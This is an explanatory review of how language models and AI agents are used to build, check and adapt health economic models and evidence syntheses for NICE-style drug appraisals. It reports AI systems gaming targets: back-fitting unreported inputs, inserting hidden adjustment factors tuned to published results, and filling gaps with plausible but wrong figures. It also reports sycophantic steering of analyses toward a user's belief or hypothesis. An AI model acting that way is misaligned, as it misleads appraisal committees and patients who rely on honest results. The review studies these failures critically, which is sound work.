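*Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling* (Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2024) divides modelling into four phases: designing the model, estimating its inputs, programming it and checking it. For the colitis injection, the design would fix the health states, how patients can move between them, and the cycle length, which is how often the model moves patients. The inputs would include the chance of relapse in each cycle, the price of the drug and the utility of each state. Economists usually write all this down in a specification before programming starts.

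The program then repeats one calculation for each cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts three months and 1,000 patients start it, 600 in remission and 400 with active disease. Leaving out surgery and deaths, if 10% of those in remission relapse and 20% of those with active disease go into remission, the next cycle starts with 600 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.2 = 620 patients in remission. The program multiplies the number of patients in each state by that state's cost and utility, applies the discount rate and adds up 40 cycles to cover ten years. Since patients move between states throughout the three months and not all at the end, many models apply a half-cycle correction, which averages the numbers at the start and end of the cycle, here giving 610.

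Economic models built with language models can contain several kinds of error. In a coding error, the program does something its author did not intend, such as charging for an injection after patients have stopped taking it. An input error is a wrong number in a correct program, such as a monthly price where the program expects a yearly one. A departure from the specification is harder to spot because the program runs and the inputs are right, but the model is not the one the economists designed. For example, it might merge two health states, or discount by the year instead of by the cycle as specified. If the specification omits a detail, the language model has to choose one, and readers may never learn that it did.

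For *Avoiding and identifying errors in health technology assessment models*, Chilcott, Tappenden and colleagues (2010) interviewed 12 experienced modellers from universities and companies. When asked to define an error, the modellers tended to describe slips and lapses, but these took up less than 20% of their discussion of error types. When they considered how a model could contribute to a bad decision, they spent 70% of the discussion on defining the question and designing the model. Most experiments with language models start after these steps.

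### How a small error in a total changes the ratio

In an invented comparison, a new drug costs £100,000 per patient and yields 6 QALYs, and the old drug costs £76,000 and yields 5. The cost-effectiveness ratio is £24,000 ÷ 1 = £24,000 per QALY. The table shows how this ratio changes if one or two of the economic model's totals are slightly wrong.

| Error | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Ratio per QALY |
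|---|---|---|---|
| None | £24,000 | 1.00 | £24,000 |
| Old drug's cost 10% too low | £31,600 | 1.00 | £31,600 |
| New drug's cost 10% too low | £14,000 | 1.00 | £14,000 |
| Both costs 10% too low | £21,600 | 1.00 | £21,600 |
| New drug's QALYs 2% too low | £24,000 | 0.88 | £27,300 |

A cost error produces a larger error in the ratio because the ratio depends on the difference between the two drugs' total costs. The old drug's cost is about three times that difference, so a 10% error in it becomes a 32% error in the ratio. The correct ratio is below NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000, while the incorrect ratio is in the upper half of that range, where recommending the drug is harder to justify. When both costs are wrong in the same direction, most of the error cancels out.

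Recent language models can make errors when they rebuild published economic models. In *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools*, a conference abstract from November 2026, Hirst and Yakob gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the articles describing two published models and asked them to rebuild each one. In a model of pain treatment, GPT-5.5 misread how long patients take the drugs. Its costs were 90.3% of the published figure for tramadol and 81.7% for buprenorphine. Claude's costs were within about 0.1% of the published figures.

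If the old drug in the invented example came out at 90.3% of its true cost and the new one at 81.7%, the extra cost would fall to about £13,100, and so would the ratio. Both language models matched the published QALY totals almost exactly, so someone who checked only the health results would have missed the cost errors.

### NICE's first experiment: rebuilding a published model

The HTA Lab had planned to rebuild NICE's lung cancer model, but that was still awaiting publication, so it used an economic model from NICE's guideline on medicines associated with dependence or withdrawal symptoms. Its partner, the consultancy Estima Scientific, used the published report to prepare a Word outline of the model and a spreadsheet of inputs. Estima's software then prompted a language model to write the program in R piece by piece, and ran and checked each piece. Estima had not tuned the software on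 this example before the first run.

The results depended on which language model the software used. Total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. With GPT-4o, the software could not produce a working model. The run with Sonnet 3.7 took 24 minutes. A person who read the 1,500 lines of code found three errors. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness was the same as in the original.

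In one exercise, the software's code contained three errors in 1,500 lines, and the two models being compared deviated by 37%. Estima attributed most of the deviation to differences in assumptions and methods, not to the coding errors, so counting those errors would have missed most of the difference between the models. A reader could have found the software's assumptions in the report it produced with the code.

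The unchanged conclusion is weak reassurance. Overstating every total by 23% would not change the ratio, but in the invented example, understating only the old drug's cost by 23% would raise it from £24,000 to about £41,500. NICE published the deviations but not the ratios, so readers of the report cannot tell how close the rebuilt model came to a different answer. NICE warns that differences this large could matter in other cases.

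Estima also tested its software on three simpler models that it chose itself. The deviations were smaller on these models, and smallest with Sonnet 3.7. But Sonnet 3.7 did worse than its predecessor on NICE's more complex model, so its results on the simpler models poorly predicted its performance on the complex one.

### NICE's second experiment: adapting a US model to the UK

Companies often build one global economic model and adapt it for each country. To test whether software could make these adaptations, the HTA Lab worked with the firm Value Analytics Labs on a US model of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit, had published the original model.

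The firm's tool, ValueGen.AI, first rebuilt the US model from the published report. The replica gave a ratio of $360,000 per QALY, 53% higher than the original $236,000. The model multiplies a basic cost for a person of a given age by a factor for the patient's health state. The replica seems to have used different basic costs, which probably caused the difference.

Value Analytics Labs judged the replica fit for purpose because the aim was to adapt the model. The tool listed the inputs that might need changing, and experts chose five: the discount rate, background mortality, costs, utilities and disease progression. The tool then searched for public UK sources and, after the team settled on the figures, put them into the code. The adapted model gave £190,000 to £250,000 per QALY, depending on whether utilities varied with age.

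Those numbers are hard to interpret. They were higher than the ratios in NICE's draft guidance on lecanemab, but there was too little information to explain the gap, and no published UK model offered a direct comparison. The error in the replica may also have remained in the UK version. Switching to British cost figures would have removed it if the fault lay only in the American figures, but not if it lay in how the code applied them. Every estimate was also more than five times the top of NICE's standard range, so this case cannot show whether the method is accurate enough for a drug close to the threshold.

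### NICE's third experiment: automated checking

The last experiment used a language model to test an economic model that people had built. The HTA Lab chose an Excel model that compared two ways of managing asthma and had already passed NICE's quality checks. Most of the 14 items on NICE's checklist are tests whose answer is known in advance. For instance, total QALYs must be zero if every utility is zero, and discounted totals must fall if the discount rate rises.

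A Python program changed the inputs, recalculated the spreadsheet and sent the new results to OpenAI's o4-mini, which judged whether each test had passed. It judged that 12 of the 14 had, in agreement with the human check. One of the other two did not apply, because the economic model had no side effects to test. In *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues leave that test out and so report 12 of 13.

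The remaining item was the test with zero utilities, which the human checker had marked as a pass and o4-mini as a fail. The economic model was sound, but someone setting up the test had forgotten to set a separate table of utilities by age and sex to zero, so patients still gained QALYs. The test passed once the team corrected the table.

This is the most encouraging of the three experiments, but the spreadsheet had no known errors, so the experiment could not show how many errors the tool would catch. A better test would plant errors and count how many the tool finds. These checks also cannot find most wrong inputs, since a model with the wrong drug price still gives zero QALYs when all utilities are zero. The HTA Lab left out harder tests, such as swapping the inputs of the two treatments or altering survival curves.

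All three experiments used outdated language models. Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and o4-mini are several generations old, and *Feasibility of Replicating a Published Health Economic Model From an ICER Report* ("ICER" here means the American institute) describes ValueGen.AI as a GPT-4-based platform. The figures of 23%, 37% and $360,000 are therefore weak evidence of what a company could achieve at the end of 2026.

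### What the early literature is worth

The HTA Lab also reviewed studies published by others. *Systematic literature review of the use of generative AI* found 25 studies, of which 16 were case studies, six were narrative reviews, two were qualitative and one was an expert opinion. More than 90% were conference abstracts from 2024 by commercial authors. Seven studies reported accuracy or error rates and three reported how long the work took. The results looked promising, but the reviewers rated the risk of bias as high.

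An abstract of a few hundred words rarely includes the prompts, the code or a list of errors, so readers cannot check the results. The authors often sell the tool they are testing, and they choose which economic models to test it on. Firms have little reason to present failures at conferences where they hope to find clients. The literature is therefore good evidence that language models can sometimes rebuild an economic model, but it does not reliably show how often they succeed.

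Few peer-reviewed studies cover economic models built with language models. *Generative AI in Health Economic Modelling* (Imre, Németh and colleagues, May 2026) excluded conference abstracts and found five studies, all of which used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Between 60% and 100% of the generated programs were free of errors, and their cost-effectiveness ratios differed from the published ones by up to 28%. No study reported how many hours experts spent writing prompts and designing the software.

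In one of the better documented early tests, Reason and colleagues had GPT-4 rebuild two published cancer models 15 times each. Fourteen of the 15 lung cancer programs and 9 of the 15 kidney cancer programs had no errors, and the error-free programs came within 1% of the published cost-effectiveness ratios. However, the researchers tested GPT-4 on the same two models they had used to refine their prompts, which they rewrote until the results stopped improving. They also gave GPT-4 finished survival curves and simplified one calculation by hand because it had too many steps. Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes the drugs that both models evaluated, paid for the study and took part in its design and writing.

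The error grading is also questionable because it was based on correction time rather than effect on the result. An error was minor if an economist could correct it in under two minutes and major if it took more than ten. A misplaced minus sign would count as minor because it takes seconds to fix, even though it can reverse the result.

### Results with newer language models

Studies from 2026 show clear progress, but their results range from near-perfect to poor, largely because they test different things.

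*Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models* gives the best figures. Amdahl and Grindley, who work for the consultancy Avalere Health, tested the company's own tool on seven economic models. The average error was 0.1% for QALYs and 0.6% for costs. For net monetary benefit, which is net health benefit expressed in money, the average error was 2% and the largest was 19%, although no total cost was off by more than 5.9%. The percentage error grew when costs were subtracted from the monetary value of the QALYs, as it does in the invented example.

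In *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in)*, Gupta, van Rensburg and colleagues at the consultancy PharmaQuant used Claude inside Excel to rebuild four published models three times each. Claude copied more than 90% of the inputs correctly, but some of the mistakes were critical, including wrong survival parameters. Its formulas were generally sound and easy to trace, but it applied cycle length, half-cycle correction and discounting inconsistently, which made the model design unstable. Accuracy for the QALY gain, the denominator of the cost-effectiveness ratio, was at best 66%.

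The results probably differ because of what the researchers supplied. Amdahl and Grindley wrote a prompt with the information needed for each model. They had chosen three published models partly for the quality of their reporting and made up the other four. Gupta and colleagues uploaded the articles and left Claude to find all the information. The first study mainly tests programming, which the tool did very well, while the second also tests reading. The errors in extracting data from trial reports suggest why reading is harder.

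The complexity of the economic model also affects accuracy. In Hirst and Yakob's other model, of cancer, Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 98% to 106% of the published QALY gain and GPT-5.5 reproduced 82.5% to 103.7%, depending on which of three structures the researchers asked for. In the invented example, a QALY gain at 82.5% of the true figure would raise the ratio from £24,000 to £29,100. Neither language model is its maker's latest, so these figures will also date quickly.

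healthyuncertainty's *Using Claude AI to replicate decision models* (2026), a blog post by a health economic modeller, gives a close view of how departures creep in. The author asked Claude 4.5 to turn a textbook chapter into reusable instructions for building models, then to compare the two. Claude found ten places where its instructions differed from the book. The author considered them generally minor, chose which to align and added some checks.

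One error concerned a line of code that discounts successive cycles by 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 years and so on. Claude first flagged the line as a possible bug, then explained it as half-cycle correction, and the author accepted this. The explanation does not fit the code, which gives each pair of cycles the same discount, as a model needs when its cycles last six months and it discounts by whole years. Half-cycle correction instead averages the numbers of patients at the start and end of a cycle. In a model with yearly cycles, the line would discount the tenth year by four years instead of nine, and count £1,000 of costs as £871 instead of £734.

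### Fitting the model to the answer

When the correct results are already known, a language model can reproduce them by fitting missing inputs to those results. Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, asked ChatGPT 5 to rebuild a 2008 model of the antidepressant venlafaxine from the published article. The code ran the first time, but its results did not match the published ones. When the researchers asked which inputs the article had not fully reported, ChatGPT listed the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of venlafaxine. It then offered to "back-fit" plausible values for them. With those values the results matched, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had successfully replicated the model.

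Economists often estimate missing inputs by working backwards, which is legitimate in itself. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) describes the standard method, calibration, in which they adjust unknown inputs until the model reproduces observed facts, such as how many people of each age have a disease or die from it. The venlafaxine exercise instead used another model's published results as its target. Many combinations of the three unknown inputs could produce the same totals. A low drug price with a high placebo relapse rate might match as well as the reverse, but the two versions would give different results once someone entered another country's price, which is how the researchers want to use the model. They later inspected the code and rebuilt the model independently, which can confirm the arithmetic but not the three guessed values.

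The same problem can go unnoticed. In a later account, healthyuncertainty describes building five models of fictional diseases, with Claude revising its code until life-years, QALYs and costs came close to published targets. The author had to train Claude, over a long process, to stop inserting hidden adjustment factors calculated from those targets. Nobody then read the code line by line. Instead, the author relied on each model matching several targets for several treatments within strict margins. That lowers the risk, since a single adjustment factor is unlikely to fit every target, but several factors could.

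### The case for using the tools

Errors in economic models built with language models should be compared with the many errors in models built by people. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) examined all 41 single-medicine appraisals that NICE completed in 2017. Only two had no reported errors. Nineteen had between one and four, 16 had between five and nine, and four had more than ten. The most common types were transcription and logic errors, at 29% each, and calculation errors, at 25%. Every company had checked its model in at least one way before submitting it. By comparison, three errors in an uncorrected first draft do not look bad.

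Language models also appear to save time, though how much is uncertain. In *Evaluating the Impact of Large Language Models*, Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues built a new cancer model and pricing tool with help from ChatGPT and Claude in 68.5 hours, against an estimated 160 for the usual approach. That is a saving of 57%, but the 160 hours is a typical figure, as no second team did the same job for comparison. They did not test accuracy. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development* (2026) reports a smaller saving of 30% to 40%. In Gupta and colleagues' study, an experienced modeller still needed four to eight hours per model to prompt and correct Claude. Estima's software needed less than 30 minutes of preparation and about ten minutes to run, but took roughly three months to develop.

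Reason and colleagues suggest having a language model build a second version of an economic model that an economist has already programmed. Where the two versions disagree, someone looks for the reason. The error may be in either version, so the language model's version can be useful even when it is wrong. People already do this with two programmers when they can afford it. With deviations like those in NICE's first experiment, differences in assumptions would hide the real errors, but the method becomes practical when the language model's errors are a fraction of a percent.

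Economists can also use language models to test more versions of an economic model. In *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI*, Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues point out that economists usually test only some of the plausible structures and data sources, because programming each alternative takes so long. Faster programming could show a committee how much the cost-effectiveness ratio depends on choices that would otherwise not be varied. The idea is sound, although Rawlinson and Reason both work for Estima, which has an interest in it.

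### Does copying a model show the ability to build one?

Estima and NICE both argue that a successful rebuild is good evidence for new models too. An economist building a new model also starts with a written design and a table of inputs, and the programming from there is much the same. The argument therefore holds for the programming, and the 2026 results make it fairly strong, but it does not cover the design or the inputs.

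Reproducing a published model is also an easier test than it seems. Developers tend to choose well-reported models, and the language model's training data may include the article or later work that reuses it. Agreement with the original counts as success even when the original is wrong, and NICE submissions suggest that such errors are common.

People also often fail to reproduce published economic models. In *Replicating Health Economic Models*, Bermejo, Tappenden and Youn (2017) tried to rebuild five recently published models by hand. They rebuilt two, both with discrepancies. They could not rebuild two others because the articles left out essential equations or probabilities, and they gave up on the fifth because its diagram did not match the model that had actually been built. A language model may therefore fail to reproduce a published figure because the article is incomplete or inaccurate,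 and an exact match from an incomplete article deserves closer checking.

Unlike a replication, a new model has no published result to compare with. Hawkins and colleagues learned that inputs were missing when their first results did not match the published ones, and Hirst and Yakob found the misread treatment duration in the same way. In a new submission, the same mistakes would produce a plausible cost-effectiveness ratio, and no mismatch would reveal them.

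Economic models are prone to input errors when the language model has to find the inputs itself. *Exploring LLMs in the conceptual and functional construction of health economic models* (2025) reported a test on a model of Alzheimer's diagnosis in which some costs were up to twice the reference values, while utilities were close. By contrast, *Benchmarking generative AI tools for cost-effectiveness analysis (CEA) model input curation* found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave similar results for a depression model, each within ten minutes, but that people still needed to confirm the citations. This agreement is only modest reassurance, because the three chatbots may have found the same unsuitable source.

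Reusing the structure of an earlier economic model is risky even for experts. Bermejo and colleagues describe NICE's appraisal of olaparib for ovarian cancer, in which the company justified its model's structure by citing an earlier appraisal of another drug. The external assessors found that the structure could not produce plausible survival predictions that matched the company's own trial. In an appraisal of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, all six companies assumed that disability on conventional treatment worsened in a straight line, because previous appraisals had done so. The assessors used a more recent study that showed otherwise. Language models trained on published economic models could spread such borrowed structures and assumptions faster.

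There is little direct evidence on errors in new economic models built with language models. As of October 2025, the HTA Lab had not tested a language model on an economic model without a published outline. Henderson and colleagues did build a new model, but measured only the hours it took. NICE's *HTA Lab projects* describes a pilot, kept separate from live guidance, in which a company will prepare an AI-assisted version of a past submission, including the design of the model. The company will already know what NICE's committee decided in that case.

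## Judgment calls that a draft does not show

In NICE's first experiment, the software's developer attributed most of the difference between the rebuilt model and the original to differing assumptions, not coding errors. Every evidence synthesis and economic model involves choices about assumptions. A language model that drafts one has to make many of these choices, often with no sign in the draft that it made them.

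A hidden judgment call is a choice among several defensible options that the draft does not disclose. Suppose a trial of the colitis injection reports remission at week 8 and at week 52, and the protocol asks only for "remission". A language model copies the week 52 figure into the data table. Anyone who checks the figure against the article will find that it is correct. But the table does not show that week 8 was also a reasonable choice, which might have favoured the older drug.

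An error differs from a judgment call because it can be checked against a right answer. If the placebo group's remission rate appears in the injection's column, the table is wrong and nobody would defend it.

The same model can give different outputs for the same prompt. This variation can expose a judgment call, as when one run returns the week 8 result and the next returns the week 52 result, but it can also come from a mistake in one of the runs. If the model returns the week 52 result every time, repeated runs do not reveal that a choice was made.

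A single hidden judgment call can favour either drug. If most of the calls in a draft favour the same drug, the draft is biased, even if each call is defensible and every number is correct.

### Where the calls arise

| Step | Options that a specialist could defend |
|---|---|
| Reading the eligibility criteria | "Standard drugs failed" covers only patients the drugs did not help, or also those who stopped because of side effects |
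| Choosing the outcome and time point | Remission judged by symptoms or by endoscopy, at week 8 or week 52 |
| Rating risk of bias | A trial that lost 12% of its patients raises some concerns, or has a high risk of bias |
| Deciding which trials to pool | All the trials, or only those with similar patients |
| Extrapolating beyond the trial | The benefit lasts for life, fades or stops |
| Choosing quality-of-life values | Values from the company's trial or from a published survey, constant or falling with age |

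Language models agree less with each other when a criterion needs interpretation. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of models averaged 0.87 on exclusion criteria and 0.78 on inclusion criteria, and agreed most on simple, objective features of a study. The reviews covered software research, but medical criteria also mix plain facts, such as whether a trial was randomised, with phrases that need interpretation, such as "inadequate response".

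Pooling decisions can change a result substantially. In the colitis example, the injection beat placebo by 6 points and the older drug beat it by 4, so the injection's indirect advantage was 6 − 4 = 2 points. Suppose the injection's 6 points are an average of 8 in patients who had never taken an advanced colitis drug and 4 in patients who had. If the older drug's trials enrolled only patients new to such drugs, comparing the two drugs in those patients alone doubles the injection's advantage to 8 − 4 = 4 points. A reviewer could defend the narrower set of trials because the patients match, or the wider set because its patients better resemble the people the NHS treats.

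The choice of quality-of-life values can matter as much. In NICE's second experiment, letting these values vary with age changed the cost-effectiveness ratio for the Alzheimer's drug by £60,000 per QALY.

### One trial, two survival forecasts

Suppose a cancer trial follows patients for two years. They die at a constant yearly rate of 0.5 on the old drug and 0.4 on the new one, which costs £10,000 more per patient. If both rates continue for life, average remaining life is one divided by the rate, or 2 years on the old drug and 2.5 years on the new one. The new drug then adds half a year of life for £10,000, or £20,000 per life year.

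The benefit might instead stop after some number of years, T, when the death rate on the new drug rises to 0.5. At that point a share e^(−0.4T) of its patients are still alive, and each can expect 2 more years instead of 2.5. The gain is therefore:

gain in life years = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.4T))

If the benefit stops after two years, when 45% of the patients on the new drug are alive, the gain is 0.5 × (1 − 0.45), or about 0.28 years, and the ratio rises to about £36,000 per life year. The table adds a second choice, the utility of each year of life, and leaves out discounting.

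| How long the benefit lasts | Life years gained | Cost per life year | Cost per QALY, utility 0.8 | Cost per QALY, utility 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For life | 0.50 | £20,000 | £25,000 | £28,600 |
| Five years | 0.43 | £23,100 | £28,900 | £33,000 |
| Two years | 0.28 | £36,300 | £45,400 | £51,900 |

All three forecasts fit the trial equally well because they are identical over the two years observed. Yet their cost-effectiveness ratios run from the bottom of NICE's standard range to far above the top. With a utility of 0.8, the benefit must last a little over three years for the ratio to fall below £35,000 per QALY, and this trial cannot show whether it does.

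A language model can build in an assumption about how long a treatment's benefit lasts without stating it. If an economist asks for a program that extrapolates survival, the simplest solution fits one curve to each group of patients and extends both. Each curve keeps its own death rate, so the benefit lasts for life, although nothing in the code explicitly sets its duration. Ending the benefit sooner would take extra code, which somebody has to request. An experienced assessor would probably ask about this assumption, since it is a familiar subject of dispute for cancer drugs. An economic model contains many smaller choices that are less likely to prompt a question.

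### Ratings of bias and certainty

Errors in risk-of-bias ratings are hard to distinguish from differences of opinion. Reviewers using RoB 2, the current Cochrane tool, judge five aspects of a randomised trial and then rate the whole trial as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models from early 2025 the full text of 200 trials and compared the models' risk-of-bias ratings with those in published reviews. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.27 and 0.39 on the 100 trials rated with Cochrane's older tool, and between 0.06 and 0.13 on the 100 rated with RoB 2.

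The models also differed from one another. ChatGPT o3 flagged 55% of the trials that the human reviewers had rated high risk, while Gemini Flash 2.0 flagged 5%. Most models were stricter than people and found at least some concerns in more than half of the trials. When a second researcher repeated the RoB 2 ratings in a new session, each model's new ratings agreed only moderately with its earlier ones (kappa 0.34 to 0.52).

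These figures look less damning when compared with how often human reviewers disagree. According to Nyrhi and colleagues, trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* gives 0.16 for the overall rating and 0.04, close to chance, for the part on departures from the planned treatment. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* notes other estimates of agreement between people, ranging from 16% to 81%.

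A model's accuracy depends on whose ratings count as correct. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers rated trials that Cochrane teams had already rated, and their consensus differed significantly from Cochrane's. The model was 57.5% accurate against Cochrane's ratings and 65% against the reviewers' consensus.

Prompts also affect the ratings. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, found slight to fair agreement between Claude 2 and Cochrane reviewers on 100 trials, and two alternative prompts raised it to moderate in two of the risk-of-bias tool's domains. Claude 2 is out of date, but newer models have to answer the same loosely worded questions. Accuracy has exceeded 85% on simpler checklists, which ask whether an article reports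 a particular fact. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) points out that review teams usually treat checklists as fixed, so nobody knows how much agreement would improve if someone split the compound questions and clarified the vague ones.

A risk-of-bias rating can change the evidence that reaches a committee, because reviewers often repeat an analysis without the high-risk trials. If a model rates the head-to-head trial of the colitis drugs as high risk and the reviewers drop it from the main analysis, the result is the same as if the search had missed the trial. If the draft doesn't mention that the rating was uncertain, the committee has no reason to ask how a lower-risk rating would have changed the result.

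After rating individual trials, reviewers rate their certainty in the whole body of evidence, usually with GRADE. It has four levels of certainty, and reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs of unpublished studies. Evidence on automating these ratings comes mostly from older machine learning. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes one tool that had an F1 score of 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency. Another was 97% accurate on imprecision and 73% on risk of bias. Imprecision depends largely on the number of patients, whereas rating inconsistency requires a reviewer to decide how much disagreement between trials is too much.

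Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's originators, wrote for the EBHC Conference in January 2026 that AI tools could not yet replace the deliberation GRADE requires. *When probiotics guidelines differ* explains that even expert panels using GRADE on the same evidence can reach different conclusions, for instance because they disagree about when a small effect matters to patients.

### The same data, many answers

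Since 2025, researchers have measured how much analytical choices affect results by having many AI agents analyse the same data. An agent here is a language model that can write and run code, look at the results and continue. The method copies earlier experiments with people. In the best-known experiment, 29 teams analysed one dataset to find out whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they did, and nine did not.

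Even a single model with a single prompt gives varying results. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on a data analysis task and found differences between runs with identical settings. One cause was how the code broke ties between records with the same date, which decided which record counted as a patient's or customer's first. Few analysts would think to report such a choice. How much the results vary also depends on the question. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* (2025), a tuned model rated the quality of the same systematic reviews 60 times, and its answers never changed on 18 of the 27 items.

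In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models to run about 5,000 analyses of three datasets. They fixed the quantity to estimate, so that every analysis answered the same question, and had another model screen each one for invalid methods. About two thirds passed, but their estimates still differed in size and sometimes in direction. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as which variables to adjust for and how to calculate standard errors.

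The uncertainty from analysts' choices can exceed the uncertainty that statisticians normally report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) collected 4,392 analyses of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, all of which had passed a review for major errors. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A confidence interval shows how much a result might change with a different sample of people, but it does not include the variation between analysts.

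The wording of the prompt is another such choice. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) cites a replication of 37 published text-labelling tasks with 18 models, in which prompt wording and similar decisions changed the labels enough to reverse statistical conclusions. Screening abstracts is also a labelling task, so when a team tries several prompts and keeps one, that choice can affect which trials enter the review.

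None of these experiments used a drug submission, and most of the data were observational. Randomised trials generally leave an analyst fewer options than observational data, but indirect comparisons and economic models leave many, so the findings are probably more relevant to those parts of a submission.

### Leaning toward the answer the user seems to want

The variation matters more because it is not neutral. Language models tend to match their answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes, which is known as sycophancy. NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) lists sycophancy among the biases that users should know about.

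Miao and colleagues tested whether a stated belief alone can change an analyst's findings. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data, question and instruction to analyse rigorously, and changed only a short paragraph describing the analyst's opinion. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents given a pro-immigration opinion tended to report that immigration raised support for welfare, while those given an anti-immigration opinion tended to report that it lowered support. The gap between the two groups was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The groups' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose which analysis to report. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real effect.

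A reviewing model passed 86% of the reports. In a sample of 40, 78% were passed by a majority of the human experts assigned to them. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, roughly what a published article would include, but could not see the analyses that the agent had discarded.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result on the same immigration question. They ran two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. Telling the agents to adopt an anti-immigration view changed their methods but hardly moved their estimates or conclusions. The study designs may explain part of the difference. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run and compared one belief with a neutral prompt, whereas Miao and colleagues used the one analysis each agent selected and compared two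 opposite beliefs. Bertran and colleagues also found that calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. It is therefore unsettled whether a user's opinion alone steers the result.

There is stronger evidence that explicit requests steer results. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to pick defensible approaches whose results best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's conclusions supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates barely changed, but fewer runs applied a prespecified rule for what would count as support, and the conclusions matched the estimates less closely. Codex's conclusions rose only from 3 supportive runs to 5, so the effect depends on the model. The equivalent in a submission would be an accurate results table with a summary that overstates the results.

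In the study by Bertran and colleagues, among runs that passed the validity screen, the share supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the one that most strongly encouraged a search for support. The gap was widest for a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, the dataset that most resembles evidence for reimbursement. The screening model, which could read the full transcript of each run, rejected 57% of runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with a neutral prompt. Transcripts evidently help the screen catch selective searches for support, but it still misses some.

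Deference can also turn a judgment call into an error. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on reproducing published analyses. In one condition, the agents were told to choose whichever defensible approach came closest to the original. Both had correctly concluded that one analysis could not be completed. When given this instruction, they filled the gaps with numbers from the article and produced plausible but wrong figures. ChatGPT similarly offered to back-fit the missing inputs of the venlafaxine model.

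### Commercial interest and cheap reruns

A company that submits evidence to an appraisal body writes the first draft, and it gains from a lower cost-effectiveness ratio because it can then ask a higher price or offer a smaller discount. If many versions of the analysis are defensible and the appraisal body sees only one, the company can choose the version that suits it without making a false statement.

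It was always possible to try many versions of an analysis and report a favorable one, but it used to take months of an economist's time. In the immigration experiment, one agent's run of about 100 analyses took 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If only one in ten defensible versions of an economic model puts a drug under the threshold, the chance that at least one of 20 independent reruns does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Twenty runs at that price would cost about $34. A full economic model would cost more to generate, but still very little compared with the revenue that depends on the decision.

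An economist can select results without intending to mislead. One who searches for mistakes when the cost-effectiveness ratio comes out at £40,000, and stops searching when it comes out at £28,000, selects results as effectively as someone who does it on purpose. The same is true of an economist who keeps rewording a prompt until the output "looks right", if that means the result the company hoped for.

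Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering, or publishing the analysis plan before they collect the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this safeguard fails when a language model does the analysis, because anyone can run the model, look at the result and change the plan before registering it. A review protocol has the same weakness if the trials are already public and a model can draft the whole review in an afternoon.

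The models' caution offers limited protection. Some agents refuse a blunt request for a significant result, but in an experiment described in *Reporting Under Pressure*, refusal depended on how the researchers framed the request. The results shifted most where the study design left the most choices open. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's restraint is useful but gives no statistical guarantee.

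### People make silent choices too

These problems predate language models. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared AI analyses of the red-card data with the 29 human ones and found that 86% of the AI analyses and 76% of the human ones leaned toward "yes". The human reports were spread more evenly between strong and weak answers. Company submissions written entirely by people also contain unexamined choices. In the rheumatoid arthritis appraisal, for example, all six companies assumed that disability would worsen at a constant rate.

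Human researchers also choose which analyses to report. Miao and colleagues had agents try thousands of analyses and compared these with the ones that human teams had reported on immigration. Among the statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' were in the most extreme 5% of what the agents had found, compared with 17% of the agents' own. This suggests that the human researchers chose more selectively than the agents, although the comparison assumes that the agents tried every analysis a reasonable person would.

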